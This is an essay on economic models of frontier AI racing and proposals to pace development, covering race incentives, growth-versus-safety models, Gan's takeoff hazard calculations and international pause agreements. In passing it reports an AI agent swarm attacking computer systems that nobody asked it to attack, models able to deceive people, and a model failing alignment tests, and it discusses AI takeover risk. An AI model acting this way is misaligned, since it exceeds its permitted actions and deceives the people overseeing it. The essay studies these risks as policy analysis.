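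*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much a race distorts decisions. If full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3 percent. Under a rule that bound all companies, a month's delay would be worthwhile for a cut of about 0.25 percent, and the rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 5.8 percent. If full speed carries a 25 percent chance instead, the racing company requires a cut of at least 1.7 percent, and the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. The exact gap between racing and the common rule depends on the assumed value of safety work, but it is large in both cases.

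One result favours the view that growth brings safety. Currie's draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) finds that if racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually stop, although often later than would be best for everyone. This is a version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that works without a planner, provided the competitors survive until they stop racing.

### What restores caution

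In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. Each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint can last if both know that the first to speed up will start a race that leaves both worse off.

Secrecy weakens that threat. If a company can develop stronger models for months before anyone notices, it can build a lead that lasts even after its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, and Anthropic says it plans to do this. Faster progress in safety also helps, as the table shows, but it doesn't rule out racing.

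Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go more slowly itself. Mergers or a cautious public project could also help. Limits on computing power are riskier because, when there are few firms, they can take resources away from safety. Jones has suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, and controlling advanced AI through international agreements like those for nuclear weapons. But he asked whether anyone could stop eight billion people from pushing a red button if they each had one.

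### What companies have done

Companies' public statements fit the models fairly well. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support, as the models predict for firms that would prefer a slower race but won't slow down alone. That month, industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be incompatible with safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these work over the long term.

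OpenAI did give up some speed that September. Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. Holding back a nearly finished product loses sales and gives rivals time, so this is better evidence of caution than a pledge would be. It shows that a company in a race will sometimes give up sales for safety when its own tests find a problem in a particular model. It is weaker evidence that the company would pay to guard against dangers its tests might miss.

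The evidence about Anthropic is less encouraging. In October, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That safety will not last as the models improve, so Anthropic would have to pay for much better safeguards just as it had more to gain from racing.

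## Whether results about general growth apply to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their basic result to a "perfectly balanced acceleration" of everything that affects the hazard rate. A company that trains a stronger AI model speeds up one technology. In the paper's counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up technology alone makes catastrophe certain.

### When safety keeps to its own timetable

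The formula behind the counterexample uses A for technology and x for the danger that remains as safety measures improve:

hazard = A · x, where A = (1 + t)^k and x = 1/(1 + t)²

Here t is time in centuries and k sets how fast technology grows. Civilization can last forever only if k is below 1.

If the hazard starts at 10 percent a century, the cumulative risk is 0.1/(1 − k), so raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers civilization's chance of lasting forever from 82 to 37 percent. If k is 1, catastrophe is certain eventually, but civilization would still have an even chance of lasting 100,000 years. Its chance of surviving the 750 years that Cowen expects would be 88 percent if k were 0.5, 81 percent if k were 1, and 47 percent if k were 2.

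The table keeps k at 0.5 and lets one or both parts of the formula jump ahead by ten years.

| What jumps ahead | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.9% |
| Dangerous technology only | 81.6% |
| Both | 82.6% |
| Protection only | 82.9% |

The differences are small because ten years is short in an example that runs over centuries. But a jump in everything improves the odds, as the general result implies, while a jump in dangerous technology alone worsens them. Whether faster AI resembles the second row or the third depends on how much it also speeds up protective work. AI can help design vaccines and test other AI systems, but it probably does less to make rival governments trust each other.

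Growiec and Prettner get a gloomier result for a world that AI runs without reducing existential risk. In one version of their model, the extinction hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises it by the same amount every year, and faster growth raises it by more. If the hazard starts near zero, increasing growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would cut humanity's expected survival time to just over a quarter of its length. They also consider a hazard that levels off, and find that a society with γ above 1 should tolerate very little extinction risk however fast AI makes the economy grow. Nobody pays for safety in these versions, which is the opposite extreme from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner.

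### Differential development

The last row of the table illustrates differential development, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology by helping the first, hindering the second, or both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the idea, and write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* similarly proposes directing scientific effort towards goals other than speed, without trying to slow science.

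In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI policy. They deny that making AI safer has to slow progress, and recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. This policy has little downside if the danger arrives slowly enough for governments to notice and act, but it gives less protection if AI systems improve faster than agencies can hire and train people.

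Differential development is harder to apply to AI than to vaccines because the same research often makes a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, predicts that regulators will find it very hard to separate the two kinds of research. It suggests making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that counted work on improving its models as safety research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the experiments less useful. The project would therefore start with a small requirement, around 5 percent of computing power, and raise it to something like 25 percent once the system worked.

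### Pethokoukis's reading

In January 2025, Pethokoukis used the growth paper to argue for faster AI development. He ended a long quotation from its introduction with a sentence about managing risks "rather than trying to slow down progress". The rest of the quotation matches the introduction to the December 2024 version, but that sentence isn't there.

His policy suggestions are more moderate than his headline. He asks what targeted regulation should look like and lists Aschenbrenner's proposals for better security at AI labs, more American computing infrastructure, a partnership between government and industry, and a nonproliferation regime. Nonproliferation would slow AI in some countries, so even this programme wouldn't speed up AI everywhere.

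Trammell and Aschenbrenner's caveats about regulation and the danger of developing new technology both apply to AI. They end their paper with a third caveat, that where they find policy strengthens the link between growth and safety, they assume the policy is optimal. If it isn't, they write, speeding up technology may lower the risk less, or even raise it. Slowing technology makes people safer only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of getting rich sooner. A race between AI companies under light regulation could be such a failure, though its harm would have to last more than a few years.

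Pethokoukis's best defence would be that slowing AI now amounts to slowing technology in general.

### If AI becomes the source of most growth

Opponents of an AI pause make this argument. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. AI would then drive most new inventions and improvements in living standards. Pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880, before most other technologies came to depend on it. People who call themselves pro-growth but favour pausing AI would therefore be opposing the source of nearly all future growth.

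The argument grows stronger as AI improves, but it applies better to a ban on using AI than to a slowdown in improving it. During a slowdown, businesses would still be learning to use the models they had. Some supporters of slowing down expect that if AI stayed at its 2027 level, growth would still rise above 5 percent a year as companies adapted it to robots. A sceptic can reply that training robots also takes a lot of computing power, partly to simulate their practice, so limits on chips would slow progress in robotics as well.

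Even a full delay may reduce welfare less than the comparison with electricity suggests. Suppose AI will raise growth from 2 to 20 percent a year, and consumption is now ten times the neutral level. Delaying this by a year leaves income 15 percent lower at every later date. But if γ is 1.5, people soon approach the ceiling on utility with or without the delay. Over a future of 750 years, the delay lowers total welfare by about 0.04 percent, so it is worth accepting to remove an extinction risk larger than that. If γ is 1, utility has no ceiling and the loss is about 0.23 percent. Both figures leave out AI's medical benefits, which would make the loss from waiting larger.

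The comparison also leaves out protection that AI doesn't speed up. If AI drove every invention but treaties and public institutions developed no faster, faster AI would still resemble the second row of the table.

Some of the same opponents deny that AI's danger is new in kind. Farming wiped out many hunter-gatherer cultures, and for their members this was the end of the world, yet history continued. These opponents suggest that history could also continue among AI systems after humans. This view changes the definition of existential catastrophe, which in the growth models is the loss of humanity. Anyone who accepts it has to be confident that the AI systems would have lives worth living. Even if they would, the rights that limit Cowen's growth rule would forbid sacrificing humanity for that future.

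### The 2026 proposals for pacing

About a week after the industry's open letter on pacing, the AI Futures Project set out four ways the American government could pace AI domestically.

| Option | Example of a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
| Compute floors | At least 70% serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous |
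| Model lag | Only models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research | Auditors have to judge what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Each company may create at most 1% existential risk a month | Assessors may be wrong, and a government could abuse their judgments |

The project would start with the simplest rule, then adopt one of the two intermediate rules, and work towards the risk ceiling, which it considers ideal. The 18-month period in Gan's models comes from the project's worked example, where it is called the takeoff. In that example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during the takeoff is 75 percent at full speed, and good rules could cut it to about 40 percent. Spread over 18 months and three companies, a 40 percent risk is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

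The project itself calls this limit enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A monthly limit also allows more total risk the longer the dangerous period lasts. If three companies each took the full 1 percent risk every month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 59 percent.

Cowen's worry about giving governments more power over AI applies most strongly to the risk ceiling. According to the project, an official could use subjective risk estimates to punish a disfavoured company, whereas a rule about shares of computing power treats every company alike.

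In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) explains why he now wants to slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers have something useful to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

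Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined legislation that would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He also rejected treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds, because developers'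 choices change the odds. This is a fair criticism of models that take the risk as given, such as Jones's first ones.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A rule that slows every company equally could help the leading company stay ahead. This is a good reason for governments to write the rules and for outsiders to check them, but it doesn't affect whether a slower pace would be safer.

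### Gan's model of a paced takeoff

Gan works out what such rules could promise in a model of the takeoff period. Both state risk and transition risk appear in it, along with a stock of safety knowledge:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, which rises from 0 to 1 during the takeoff. h is the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in the world, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and Ḟ is the speed of progress. S is safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model.

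In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort adds the same amount of knowledge whether AI is weak or strong, and half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power. Safety progress therefore depends largely on how much time has passed, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, so a company that moves through the capability levels faster has less safety knowledge at each one.

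At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. At the hazard rate reached by the end, one more month would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap each company's monthly risk at about 1.6 percent and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot take the lead. To meet the cap, safety research has to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57. That takes at least 17 of the 30 months available, even with all computing power devoted to it. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

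Under the policy that comes closest to this limit, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year and doesn't improve its models. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company needs only an eighth of that power, instead of half, to match the original pace. It can use the rest for more safety research.

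The table compares three versions. Gan measures the cost as the value of AI services customers lose, and productivity as a multiple of the scenario's value.

| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing for safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% | 100% |
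| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% for safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

The 8 percent in the second row is the risk if productivity is only 0.69. At the scenario's productivity, the risk is 2 percent. The rows for full speed and the other paced policies use the scenario's productivity, at which the third row's policy slightly exceeds the ceiling.

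A government would find even the cheaper policies very hard to sustain in an economy that depended on AI, though the five-year figures make them look easy. The policy in the second row cuts customers off from AI services for two and a half years, and the one in the last row does so for seven and a half months.

The fall from 75 to 8 percent depends on the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan uses as inputs and does not present as estimates. The project supplied the 75 percent, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 percent, the project's figure. The model therefore can't test whether delay makes AI safer, because its inputs already include that assumption. It can be used to work out which rules would follow if the assumption were true.

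The benefit is smaller if the forecast risk is lower. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk, as some surveys of AI researchers suggest, and safety research worked equally well, the policy in the second row would lower the risk to about 0.6 percent, with the same loss of services.

If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk of catastrophe, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. The compute floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a 21-month model lag would raise it by 16.8. Learning first also works less well if lessons from weak models don't carry over to strong ones. If half the knowledge fades during the takeoff, the two-stage policy needs safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

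### When a month's delay is worth it

Gan gives a simple test for whether to wait. Let m be the share of all later danger that a month of safety research removes, A the cumulative risk still ahead, and w the hazard of keeping the present model in use. For a short pause, after which development resumes at its old pace, each month lowers the total risk by:

m · A − w

At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. A month's pause therefore removes about 0.119 of cumulative risk and adds about 0.002, a net reduction of 0.117. Later months reduce the risk by less because earlier ones have already removed some of it. A full year's pause lowers cumulative risk from 1.386 to 0.511, which gives the 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

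Safety research must remove at least w/A, or 0.17 percent, of later danger per month. The scenario assumes it removes about fifty times as much. Halving every hazard halves both w and A, so this threshold depends on how dangerous today's models are compared with future ones, not on how dangerous AI is overall.

By month 16 of a full-speed takeoff, the result of the test is reversed. A pause with safety research at its usual level then adds more risk than it removes, because the model in use is already so dangerous and so little of the takeoff remains.

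The same test shows why Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour speed. In their simulation, the hazard rate in 2024 is 0.1 percent a year and the cumulative risk ahead is 0.43. Pausing all technology for a year would be worthwhile if people used the time to remove more than about 0.23 percent of later danger. In their model, people can't do this, because protection comes from better technology and greater wealth, and a pause provides neither. In Gan's scenario, delay is better because safety researchers keep learning while capability stands still. Amodei's claim that current models are a "gold mine" for alignment research supports Gan's assumption, but nobody has measured m.

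People also disagree about when to pause. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay late in the takeoff, when smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the very start, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent if the company moves its capability research into safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to start is about month nine, but waiting until then only lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start. Pausing early seems safer when nobody knows which case holds, though a company that pauses too early may learn lessons that don't apply to later models.

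The test counts only the risk of catastrophe, not the ordinary deaths during a delay that Bostrom includes.

### What a rival changes

The AI Futures Project thinks China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The project treats that year as the time the United States has to pace its own development, after which it could speed up again.

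*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a follower that keeps racing. In its example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. A risk ceiling or a model lag lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe, but raises the chance that someone does. Both rules cause most of their delay late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up with very capable models of its own. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project's ideal rule could therefore be a poor choice if China doesn't also slow down, which supports part of Cowen's objection to acting alone.

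Cowen also thought that nobody could arrange a joint halt. In Gan's model, two countries can sustain one out of self-interest if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than that country gains from the pause. This becomes harder over time because computing power keeps increasing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause, but fewer than six after two years.

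With the costs and benefits that Gan assumes for each country, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring to about 32. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't start. The AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China agreement includes a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or much larger gains from cooperation than in Gan's example.
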